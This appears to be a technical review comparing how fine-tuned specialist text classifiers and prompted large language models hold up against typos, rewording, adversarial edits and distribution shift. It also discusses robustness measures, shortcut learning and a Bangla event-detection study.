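# Robustness of large language models and fine-tuned specialist models to input perturbations in text classification

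## Two kinds of classifier and how their robustness is measured

Text classification assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Companies use it to route customer messages, and social scientists use it to code more documents than a team could read. Two kinds of model now do most of this work. The first, the specialist, is a usually small model that its developers trained on labelled examples of the one task it performs. The second, the prompted LLM, is a general-purpose large language model that the user gives written instructions for the task but does not train on the task's data.

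A classifier is robust if its answers stay correct when the text changes in ways that should not matter, such as a typing error or a different choice of words. Whether large language models or fine-tuned specialist models are more robust depends on the kind of change and how its effect is measured, so we need to define the changes and the measures before comparing the models.

### One complaint, two routes

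Suppose a shop sorts complaints into billing, delivery, technical fault and other, and receives this one: "You charged my card twice for one order and nobody answers the phone."

A specialist first cuts the text into tokens (whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary) and puts a special marker token in front. An encoder such as BERT or DeBERTa then processes all the tokens at once. Each token has a list of numbers attached to it, around a thousand in a large encoder, and every layer of the network updates each list with information from the others. After the last layer, the numbers at the marker stand for the complaint as a whole. The standard recipe, which *DeBERTaV3* (2021) also follows, puts a classification layer on top of them. That layer computes one score z per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

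p(billing) = exp(z for billing) / (sum of exp(z) over all four labels)

With scores of 4 for billing, 1 for delivery, 0.5 for technical fault and 0 for other, billing gets a probability of 91%. Training adjusts the weights to raise the correct label's probability on the labelled examples. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) trained the encoder and classification layer together this way on up to 560,000 labelled texts.

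An LLM takes the same complaint, preceded by an instruction to choose the department that should handle it and answer with one of four words. Most LLMs are decoders, which predict the next token from the tokens so far. Given the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To get a label, one can either compare the probabilities of the four permitted answers and take the highest, or let the model write a reply and have a program search it for a label.

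Reading an LLM's written answer can add errors unrelated to understanding the complaint. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, scored the same LLMs by written answer and by answer probabilities. On a test with 150 customer intents, Qwen3.6-27B scored 68.3% by written answer and 91.2% by answer probabilities. In 160 of 600 replies, it wrote the option's code followed by its description, but the program accepted only the code. Accepting those replies raised the written-answer score to 90.7%. Gemma-4-31B picked the same option under both methods on nearly every item, so the problem depends on the model.

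Reading token probabilities would avoid this, but it is often impossible with hosted models. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) called 19 LLM services, and none returned usable token probabilities. They also point out that a failed extraction produces a wrong label instead of an error message. In a robustness test, a typo that changes only the form of the reply can therefore look like one that changed the classification.

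Typed decision models, available since September 2026, fall between the two kinds of classifier. A typed decision model, such as TypeSafe's Jev, takes an instruction and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. This report counts these models as prompted because users don't train them.

### Size and task training are different things

Studies usually compare a small model trained on the task with a large model that was not, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from size. Small and large models, each with and without training on the task, make four combinations.

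| | Trained on the task's labels | Prompted only |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under about half a billion parameters) | Specialist, e.g. RoBERTa or DeBERTa after fine-tuning | Zero-shot entailment classifier |
| Large (billions of parameters) | Fine-tuned LLM, e.g. Qwen3.8-27B after training on the task | Prompted LLM, e.g. Gemma-4-31B or GPT-4o |

The entailment classifier, in the top right cell, is the least familiar. It is a small encoder trained to judge, in general, whether one sentence follows from another. It classifies the complaint by scoring whether "this text is about billing" follows from the text, then does the same for the other labels. "Zero-shot" means that the classifier gets no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt contains a handful.

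Each study in the following sections fits in this grid. A study that fills only the top left and bottom right cells compares models that differ in both size and task training. The models usually also differ in architecture (encoder versus decoder), which the grid does not separate from size.

The bottom left cell is the most informative, but few studies fill it. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) gave the same 500 training labels to small encoders and to Qwen3.8-27B, which they tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. For each task, they took the performance gap between Jev with a plain prompt and the best method in the task's source paper, and measured how much of it each model closed. Over 13 test configurations, the encoders closed a median of 59% of the gap and the tuned LLM 97%. The LLM was significantly ahead of the encoder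 on nine configurations and behind on none. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024), which covers the same three cells, also got its best results from a fine-tuned LLM, Llama3-70B, on news topics and on requests to a voice assistant.

So size does help once both models are trained on the task, at least when labels are scarce. Five hundred labels is not many for an encoder. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026), an encoder that routes support tickets rose from 79.8% accuracy with 564 training examples to 86.9% with 2,818. Those tickets were synthetic, but the gain suggests that Šuppa and Kopčan's encoders would have improved with more labels. Šuppa and Kopčan also tuned the encoders only lightly and ran the LLM once per configuration.

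### Where the two kinds stand on clean text

Before anyone misspells anything, specialists lead on most tasks that have labels to train on. The lead can be tiny or enormous. Rafe and Das tested three of the four cells on identical items, with these accuracies in percent:

| Task (number of labels) | Specialist: DeBERTa-v3-large | Prompted LLM: Gemma-4-31B, written answer | Small, prompted: DeBERTa-v3 entailment |
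|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant requests, CLINC-150 (150) | 95.3 | 94.2 | 50.7 |
| Bank queries, Banking77 (77) | 95.0 | 82.1 | 68.3 |
| Business workflow decisions (2 to 5) | 79.3 | 74.1 | 41.1 |
| Emotion, labels from hashtags (6) | 93.8 | 47.4 | 65.1 |
| Emotion, labels that raters agreed on (6) | 75.6 | 57.3 | 49.0 |
| Politeness (3) | 72.9 | 66.1 | 40.0 |
| Will this conversation turn hostile? (2) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 51.4 |
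| Does this speaker hold power? (2) | 58.6 | 61.4 | 51.4 |

DeBERTa-v3-large had the highest accuracy of any model in the study on all of these tasks except the last, though its lead over Gemma on CLINC-150 was not statistically significant. The small prompted model scored 50.7% on CLINC-150, and either task training or greater size alone raised accuracy to about 95%. On the bank queries, task training raised accuracy clearly more than size did.

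In the first of the two emotion rows, the label treated as correct comes from the post's hashtag, and the specialist leads Gemma by 46 points. In the second, several human raters agreed on the label, and the lead shrinks to 18 points. Two small decision models whose training data included the hashtag corpus scored about 80% on the first task, far above the other prompted models, but had no advantage on the second. Much of the 46-point margin therefore seems to come from familiarity with how one dataset assigns its labels, which may not help much on other data.

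Šuppa and Kopčan reached a similar conclusion by replacing the classifiers in 24 published papers with Jev, given a plain prompt, and keeping the original test sets and metrics. Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the task's labels, and on all eight of the others. Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of the 34 shortfalls mainly to annotation conventions that the label's name leaves out. In one hate-speech dataset, for instance, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups, and Jev gave that label to 85 posts while the annotators gave it to 150. Such conventions probably explain only part of the gap, since writing them into the prompt raised scores by just 2.5 points. The test sets were also mostly chosen to be hard, so 12 in 46 is not an estimate of how Jev would do on classification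 in general.

Fine-tuned models can outperform closed LLMs as well as open ones like Gemma. Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 LLMs, including the closed models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks from computational social science without giving them examples. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large beat the best LLM on 9 of 17 tasks, even though the best LLM for each task was chosen by its score on the test items, which favours the LLMs. On five of those nine tasks, the gap was under four points of macro-F1, a score that averages over labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The RoBERTa figures date from 2023 and include at least one failed training run, in which RoBERTa scored 3.0 on recognising features of Indian English, while guessing gets 3.3.

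The differences are smaller on older, easier benchmarks. In Valdes Gonzalez's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the best encoder on IMDB film reviews by 96.5 to 94.8 in macro-F1 and tied with it on short sentiment phrases. The encoders won on news topics, 94.6 to 91.4, and narrowly on classifying encyclopedia entries. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) had already found that fine-tuned models generally do better, in a comparison that included GPT-4 and Claude Opus.

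The two kinds of classifier often perform differently on unperturbed text, and some of the usual robustness measures are quite sensitive to this difference.

### Four ways to disturb a text

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input text. Studies use three sorts, plus a fourth kind of test in which nobody edits anything. Here is what each would do to the complaint about the double charge:

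- Random noise: a program swaps, drops or adds characters without regard to meaning. "You chraged my card twice for one oder and nobody answers the phone."
- Designed rewriting: a person, a rule or another model rewords the text on purpose. "Two charges for a single order, and no one picks up when I call."
- Searched-for changes: a program tries many small edits against one particular classifier and keeps one that makes it wrong. It might find that "You debited my card twice" sends the complaint to technical fault.
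- Distribution shift: the texts come from a source that the training data did not cover. The shop opens a chat channel and gets "dbl charge on cc again!! phone line dead".

With the first two, and with distribution shift, researchers can test every classifier in a comparison on the same texts. A search produces different texts for each classifier, so its results show how well a model withstands an attacker who is allowed a given number of attempts. LLMs are also subject to prompt sensitivity, where rewording the instruction changes the answer even though the complaint stays the same.

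Most robustness studies train the specialist model on clean text and perturb only the test set. *LLM-Based Robust Product Classification in Commerce and Compliance* (2024) did this with a DeBERTaV3-base product classifier, on the grounds that such systems are trained on clean data but receive messy inputs in practice.

All the edits above are label-preserving, meaning the right answer is still billing. A label-changing edit alters the right answer. For example, "You charged my card once but the order never came, and nobody answers the phone" belongs to delivery, so a classifier that still predicts billing is wrong. An edit meant to preserve the label can easily change it by accident. One wrong letter turns "I did not get a refund" into "I did now get a refund", and a study that treats this as harmless noise will count the correct answer as an error.

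### The measures

Write A for the share of original texts that a classifier labels correctly, and A′ for the same share after perturbation. Four measures cover most of the literature:

- Accuracy drop = A − A′, in percentage points
- Relative drop = (A − A′) / A
- Flip rate = items whose predicted label changes after a label-preserving edit / all items
- Attack success rate = correctly classified texts for which a search finds an edit that makes the model wrong / all correctly classified texts

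Some benchmarks define their own scores on top of these, such as FLUKE's unrobustness score and the BODEGA score for searched-for changes.

Two models can rank differently depending on how robustness is measured. Suppose customers' spelling gets worse, and model A's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% while model B's falls from 80% to 76%. Model B has the smaller drop, but model A is still more accurate on the misspelled text.

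| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original texts | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy on perturbed texts | 85% | 76% |
| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 4 points |
| Relative drop | 10.5% | 5% |
| Wrong labels per 1,000 perturbed complaints | 150 | 240 |

B is the more robust model by either drop, but it sends 90 more complaints per thousand to the wrong department. A is the better choice for a shop that has to pick one, whatever the share of misspelled messages, because it is more accurate on both clean and misspelled messages. More severe noise could change that. If both drops grew in proportion to the amount of noise, the two models would be equally accurate, at 70%, at two and a half times this noise level, and B would be the better choice beyond that.

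Flip rate can rank the models differently again. Khan and Misri divide flips into broken ones, where a right answer becomes wrong, and healed ones, where a wrong answer becomes right. The accuracy drop is the broken share minus the healed share, while the flip rate is the sum of the two plus any changes from one wrong label to another. Suppose A's 10-point drop consists of 10 broken answers per hundred and none healed, while B's 4-point drop consists of 14 broken and 10 healed. Then B has the smaller accuracy drop but flips on at least 24% of complaints, compared with 10% for A.

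Khan and Misri trained the same encoder four times on the same examples, changing only the random seed. The four versions scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, but any two typically disagreed on 9.5% of the items. Some models also give different answers to identical input. Rafe and Das repeated identical yes-or-no workflow questions to Jev and found that 1.3% of the answers came out differently. For such a model, a flip rate of 2% after adding typos would be little evidence that the typos had an effect. It would be better evidence for the open models in the same study, which gave identical output every time.

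Attack success rate has the same weakness as the accuracy drop, because it counts only the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a search succeeds against 40% of model A's correct answers and 30% of model B's, B appears more robust. But accuracy under attack, which is clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), is 57% for A and 56% for B.

### Two traps

A model that always gives the same label never flips its prediction and loses no accuracy on label-preserving edits, so it is perfectly robust by these measures. This problem can arise in practice. On the workflow decisions in Rafe and Das, a baseline that ignores the input scored 47.0%, while two versions of Laya, a small encoder-based decision model, scored 36.6% and 34.9%. On CLINC-150 with 50 options, the option descriptions no longer fitted into the input of Laya's English version, which then chose from the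 first fifth of the list for 83.7% of the requests and was right on 2% of them. A spelling mistake in the request could hardly disturb answers that depend so much on list position. Plain accuracy exposes such a model, and so does a set of edits that change the correct label, because an unchanging answer is then wrong.

The second problem is that the accuracy of a model near chance can't fall much further. Gemma's accuracy at predicting whether a conversation will turn hostile is 58.8%, which is 8.8 points above chance, so a perturbation that destroyed all of its skill would lower its accuracy by only 8.8 points. On CLINC-150, where guessing gets less than 1%, the same model could lose more than 93 points. Dividing the drop by the accuracy above chance, (A − A′) / (A − c), where c is the accuracy of guessing, makes the two tasks comparable. By this measure, a 4-point drop would be a 45% loss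 on the first task and a 4% loss on the second. With only 500 test items, though, an accuracy of 58.8% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the corrected figure for the first task would be very uncertain.

Whether a classifier scores near chance depends on both the model and the task. On the question of which speaker holds power, the specialist and the LLMs in Rafe and Das all scored between 55% and 64%. Claude Opus 5 reached a macro-F1 of 71.1 on the same task in Ibrahim and Zaki, so the lower scores don't show that the text lacks the answer. A perturbation test on this task could be informative about Opus 5 but would reveal almost nothing about the other models.

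## Reasons to expect one kind to be more robust

Specialist models are trained on task labels, whereas prompted LLMs rely on pretraining (earlier training on huge amounts of general text). This difference suggests that they have different weaknesses, so we can predict which kind should cope better with each type of perturbation before looking at the comparisons.

### Shortcuts in the training labels

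Fine-tuning rewards any feature that predicts the label in the training set. If nearly all of the shop's billing complaints contain the word "card" and few other messages do, a specialist model can score well by relying on that word. It may then misfile "I paid by bank transfer and you took the money twice". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use.

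Ordinary test sets often don't reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answers there too. Researchers therefore build test sets on which the shortcut gives wrong answers. HANS does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but a model that relies on word overlap would predict that it does, because every word in the first sentence also appears in the second.

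McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS after examining MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. They found 2,158 pairs that support the rule "if all the words in the second sentence appear in the first, the second follows from the first" and 261 that contradict it. The rule is right on 89% of the pairs it covers, and its errors make up less than 0.07% of the training set, so a model gains almost nothing in training by learning the exceptions.

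BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, it was almost always right where the word-overlap rule gives the correct answer, and far below chance where it doesn't. It scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS, but did about equally well whether or not the rule gave the correct answer.

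*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to paraphrases, with pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". In its experiments, a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions from the website Quora scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about the same.

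More labelled training examples can fix these failures. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training set raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85%, and adding 30,000 HANS-like examples largely fixed the HANS failures. But the improvement doesn't always extend to patterns missing from the new examples. When McCoy and colleagues left passive sentences whose correct answer was "follows" out of the added examples, BERT scored 0% on them.

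Using a larger specialist does not reliably improve robustness either. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports the trend in its title, but in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), RoBERTa-large scored 39.5% on PAWS, below the smaller RoBERTa-base at 42.6%.

HANS and PAWS both use sentence pairs, while most text classification concerns single texts. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for shortcuts in both. They found surface patterns that correlate with a label, edited the patterns out while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's probabilities moved. The results varied a lot by task:

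- On MNLI, BERT depended on 9 of 10 patterns and RoBERTa, which has stronger pretraining, on 6. RoBERTa also scored 74.5% on HANS, against 52.4% for BERT.
- On film reviews, BERT depended on none of the 13 patterns they could test. Words that express an opinion are legitimate evidence of sentiment.
- On toxic comments, both models depended on patterns such as mentions of a demographic group. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% overall but 59.0% on the worst combination of label and group, and RoBERTa did slightly worse there, at 55.7%.

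The shortcut argument therefore predicts severe failures for specialists on some tasks and hardly any on others.

### What prompting avoids

Prompting alone doesn't fit an LLM to the quirks of one labelled dataset. The cleanest way to test whether this matters is to compare the same model when prompted and when fine-tuned. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) did this with RoBERTa-large in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They first prompted the model to fill a blank between two sentences with "yes", "maybe" or "no", then fine-tuned it on 512 examples per label.

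| Test | Prompted only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy, %) | 51.1 | 84.3 |
| HANS (accuracy, %) | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| Quora duplicates (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 |
| PAWS (F1) | 51.8 | 29.6 |

Size and architecture stayed the same, so task training must have caused both the losses on HANS and PAWS and the much larger gains on ordinary text. A penalty on moving the weights far from their pretrained values kept HANS accuracy at 60.2% and lowered the MNLI score by only 1.6 points.

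Results from a comparison that includes an actual LLM are similar but less clear. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3, given 16 examples in the prompt, with fine-tuned encoders. On PAWS, GPT-3 scored 73.7% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, but always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69% if the test pairs had the same mix of labels as the full Quora part of PAWS. From MNLI to HANS, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for GPT-3 and 12.0 for RoBERTa, but RoBERTa was still slightly more accurate on HANS, at 77.1% to 75.3%.

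Si and colleagues also used reading questions that experts had minimally edited to change the correct answer. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.0% on these questions, while a smaller RoBERTa's fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. This fits the idea that specialist models miss small edits that change the correct answer.

### LLMs have shortcuts too

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several LLMs on HANS and on altered MNLI pairs. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly classified every HANS pair where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. But when they added an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The addition doesn't change the correct label, but it contains a negation, which often accompanies the contradiction label in such datasets.

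Adding examples to the prompt can lower accuracy on pairs where word overlap is misleading. Three examples cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on these pairs from 83.8% to 38.7%, but raised it from 69.5% to 93.3% on pairs where overlap gives the right answer. GPT-3.5 may have relied more on overlap, or it may have answered "entailment" more often regardless of overlap. Results on HANS can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because the two sentences overlap in every pair. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to 75.3%.

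Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted a shortcut in prompts containing four labelled examples by adding "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one label. They then added the same sentence to test texts with the other label. On film reviews, the accuracy of OPT-13B, an open LLM, fell from 96.0% to 62.3%. Adding the sentence only to the prompt or only to the test texts made little difference, so the model had evidently linked the sentence to the label.

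The larger models in this experiment often lost more, but not on every dataset. OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend in *DecodingTrust* (2023), where misleading examples affected GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. All of these LLMs are now old, and the effects may not be the same size in current ones.

Leaving out the examples doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers also train LLMs on collections of instructions that include classification datasets. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that models can associate a sentence pattern with a subject area. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on the sentiment of tweets when the prompt kept the task's usual sentence pattern, and 0.48 when it used a pattern from another area. Some of that drop could come from prompts that described the task less clearly. On an inference task, Llama-4-Maverick's score fell only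 from 0.84 to 0.81.

### How a typing error reaches the model

Because both kinds of classifier normally read tokens and not letters, a single wrong letter can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. BERT's tokeniser takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on what remains. Suppose a small vocabulary contains "charged", "ch", "##rage" and "##d", where ## marks a piece that continues a word. The misspelling "chraged" then goes through these steps:

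1. The tokeniser looks for "chraged" and doesn't find it.
2. It drops letters from the end until it finds a match, "ch".
3. It looks for the longest continuation that starts "raged" and finds "##rage".
4. Only "##d" is left.

The tokenizer keeps "charged" as one token but splits the typo "chraged" into three, [ch, ##rage, ##d]. The model's embedding for "charged" reflects how people use the word, but the model doesn't use that embedding when it reads the three pieces. It has to infer the meaning from the pieces together and from nearby words such as "card" and "twice".

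Real typos vary in how much they change a word's tokens. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), BERT's tokeniser splits "robustness" into "robust" and "##ness", and an extra s at the end only adds "##s". In an LLM example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), the typo removes the original token: "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable than those that use smaller pieces.

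The position of the typo matters as well. In *Adv-BERT*, a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews scored 92.9% on clean text. One typo in a random word lowered this to 86.1%. A typo in the least informative word lowered accuracy by about a point, while one in the most informative word lowered it to 69.0%. A typo should therefore have less effect on a long complaint with several signs of a billing problem than on a short review with one telling adjective.

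Tokenisation alone gives neither kind an advantage. LLMs may be more robust because their web-scale pretraining includes a lot of informal text and misspelled words in context. Encoders also get general pretraining, so this is a difference of degree, but they are usually fine-tuned on clean text. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that larger models handle typos better, though typos still lower their performance.

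### Tracing typos inside a model

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked at what typos do to a model's internal state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list of numbers x at each token as a combination of a few "features", many of which people can interpret:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

Here z holds the strength of each feature, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of z, which keeps most features at zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, x has 4,096 numbers and z has 65,536. An input unlike the model's training text would probably switch on more features.

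The researchers added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with ones on nearby keys or changing capitals, but left numbers and instructions intact. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model. More features became active in Llama as the number of typos increased.

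Llama's 16-point loss is probably larger than the usual effect of typos. On a version of the test designed to exclude questions that models had seen in training, Llama's score fell only from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of the words. Some of the original loss may have occurred because typos made memorised questions harder to recognise.

Suresh and colleagues also trained a small model on clean stories, one letter per token, so that typos couldn't change how words split. It still activated nearly 30% more features when every word had a typo. Typos therefore affect models partly because they are unfamiliar, not only because they break up tokens. Llama's internal states for clean and misspelled stories overlapped more, which the researchers attribute to its broader pretraining.

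It is less clear that the extra features cause the errors. When the researchers trained Llama to make its features on faulty speech transcripts resemble those on clean text, its score on questions about the transcripts rose by 8.9 points. But its score on clean text also rose, by 7.9 points, so most of the gain may have had little to do with noise.

The study tested LLMs on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and had no trained specialist for comparison. It shows that typos can harm LLMs' performance, but not whether they would harm a specialist's more or less on a classification task.

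### What a trained decision boundary protects

A specialist model always returns one of its fixed labels and takes no instructions, so it avoids two weaknesses of LLMs, which can give replies that can't be read as a label and can change their answers when the prompt is reworded.

Training on many examples should also make a fine-tuned model's answers harder to change. In the complaint about the double charge, billing scored 4 and the runner-up, delivery, scored 1. A perturbation has to close that gap of 3 before the answer can change to delivery. With two labels, the usual training loss is log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the correct label's score minus the other's. The loss falls from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.05 at a gap of 3, so training keeps widening the gap on typical examples. A prompted LLM gets no such training on the user's labels. If two label names overlap in meaning, their probabilities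 may be close, and a small rewording could change the answer.

A wide gap can make a wrong answer just as hard to change, as BERT's results on swapped sentences suggest. A wide gap probably also protects answers less on texts unlike the training examples.

Finally, a model that distinguishes finer shades of meaning may also change its answer after smaller edits. Replacing "annoyed" with "furious" in a complaint doesn't affect which department should handle it, but could change an LLM's answer if the labels are degrees of urgency. Annotators using a coarser scheme might keep the old label and count the LLM's new answer as an error. The same sensitivity helps when an edit does change the correct label. This argument is plausible but has less direct evidence than the one about shortcuts.

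### Predictions

These predictions are for a specialist trained on clean text and an LLM prompted without examples.

| Perturbation | Expected to hold up better | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | LLM, by a modest margin | Its pretraining included more misspelled text, but typos break tokens for both |
| Rewording that keeps the label | Depends on the task | Specialists may rely on particular words; LLMs may react to shades of meaning |
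| Small edits that change the label | LLM | A specialist's shortcut can survive the edit and keep the old answer in place |
| Searched-for changes | LLM | A search can target the few words on which a specialist relies |
| Texts from a new source | LLM | Shortcuts and decision boundaries fitted to the old source may no longer work |
| Rewording of the instruction | Specialist | It has no instruction |

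## Tests with typing errors and transcription noise

Typing errors are easy to test, because a program can add them to any dataset at a chosen rate and the correct label rarely changes. Speech-recognition software makes other kinds of errors, such as replacing a word with one that sounds similar. Both kinds of errors should reduce the accuracy of LLMs somewhat less than that of specialist models, since LLMs' pretraining probably included more messy text. In the most detailed comparison so far, LLMs did lose less accuracy, but the best specialist model still had the highest average score on noisy text.

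### Early comparisons

Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, fine-tuned or downloaded task-trained versions of three small models: BERT, the decoder GPT-2, and T5, which combines an encoder with a decoder. Because all three were small and task-trained, the comparison mostly concerns architecture. The researchers changed characters in the test texts with a probability of 10% and reported the share of its original score that each model kept.

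Architecture made almost no difference in classifying the sentiment of short film-review snippets. BERT, T5 and GPT-2 all fell to about 79% accuracy on the misspelled text, from between 91% and 94% on the original text. GPT-2 kept 86% of its original accuracy, while BERT and T5, which had started slightly higher, kept 84%.

GPT-2 ranked as the most robust model overall, partly because of results like those on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. GPT-2 kept 97% of its accuracy there, while BERT kept only 43%. But GPT-2 had little accuracy to lose, since it scored just 72% on the clean pairs and a model that always answered "paraphrase" would have scored nearly as well, at about two thirds. BERT's accuracy fell to about 36%, close to what a model would get by calling almost every pair different. It may have treated misspelled words as different words.

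In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) added larger models to the comparison, but they tested embeddings rather than classification. They measured the cosine similarity between a model's embeddings of a clean text and a corrupted copy, where 100 means the two point in the same direction. On film reviews with five kinds of corruption, OpenAI's embedding model scored 94, BERT 95 and Llama 3 only 70.

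These similarity scores are weak evidence of whether a classifier's labels would change. Two embeddings can be very similar and still fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary, and some models produce similar embeddings for almost any two texts. Llama's similarity also rose by 54% when the researchers joined up to ten sentences, so its low scores partly reflect the length of the texts. Some of the corruptions also replaced words with their antonyms, which should change a robust model's embedding.

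### Event detection in Bangla

The most detailed comparison covers Bangla, a language with few pretrained encoders. Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Text*, collected 9,979 sentences, 5,320 from newspapers and 4,659 from automatic transcripts of television news. Two annotators labelled each sentence independently, and the researchers discarded about 18% of the annotated sentences during quality control.

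The task is to find the word that signals an event and assign it one of 40 event types. In "The injured student was successfully rescued", for example, "injured" signals an injury. This differs slightly from the classification tasks in the earlier sections because the model labels words within a sentence instead of the whole text. An encoder gives every token a label. An LLM answers 40 prompts per sentence, one for each event type, and writes out the signal word if it finds one.

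Sijan and colleagues trained four encoders and four LLMs on the same clean newspaper sentences. The encoders included XLM-R, which is multilingual, and BanglaBERT, a Bangla model. The researchers updated all of the encoders' weights but fine-tuned the LLMs with LoRA. Because both kinds of model were trained on the task, the study compares specialists with fine-tuned LLMs and can't show how an LLM would perform with prompting alone. It tests the combined effect of size and architecture.

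They tested each model on three kinds of text:

- 816 clean newspaper sentences.
- 954 sentences from the television transcripts, with whatever errors the speech recogniser had made.
- The same 816 newspaper sentences with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the words misspelled. The program that added the errors imitates people typing Bangla on an English keyboard, who hit neighbouring keys, confuse letters that sound alike and get joined consonants wrong.

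The table gives macro-F1 scores, and each misspelling score is the average over the four levels of misspelling. The last column is the clean score minus the mean of the two noisy scores. The LLMs' prompts included a definition of each event type.

| Model (parameters) | Clean news | Transcripts | Misspelled news | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large (550M) | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 11.4 |
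| BanglaBERT large (335M) | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 14.6 |
| XLM-R base (270M) | 67.4 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| BanglaBERT base (110M) | 67.4 | 56.8 | 51.4 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.3 | 48.8 | 45.1 | 5.3 |

The encoders all scored higher than the LLMs on clean text, but their scores fell more when noise was added. Sijan and colleagues conclude that LLMs are markedly more robust, which is true if robustness is measured by the drop in score. XLM-R large is still the best choice for misspelled text, where it scored 61.4 against 54.6 for the best LLM. The smaller XLM-R also scored higher than all four LLMs on misspelled text.

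The choice is closer on transcripts, where Gemma 3 4B scored 59.5 and XLM-R large 56.9. For a news monitor that handles both clean articles and transcripts, Gemma would overtake XLM-R large only if about four in five sentences were transcripts, assuming the overall score is roughly the weighted average of the scores on each. Gemma would also need 40 prompts per sentence.

The two encoder families differ from each other as much as encoders differ from LLMs. Misspellings lowered the score of BanglaBERT large by 18.7 points, XLM-R large by 9.2 and Gemma 3 4B by 6.9. The study therefore doesn't show that encoders in general are fragile. It doesn't isolate the reason for the difference between the two families, but they have different vocabularies and pretraining text.

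### What the transcripts and misspellings measure

The misspelled sentences are copies of the clean ones with misspellings added, so any drop in performance on them comes from the misspellings. The transcripts are different sentences, taken from speech. They are shorter on average and contain colloquial words and dialect verb forms as well as recognition errors. A model trained on newspapers could do worse on them even if the speech recogniser had made no mistakes, so they partly test distribution shift. XLM-R large's performance dropped more on the transcripts than on the misspelled text, while BanglaBERT large's dropped less, so the two tests don't seem to measure the same weakness.

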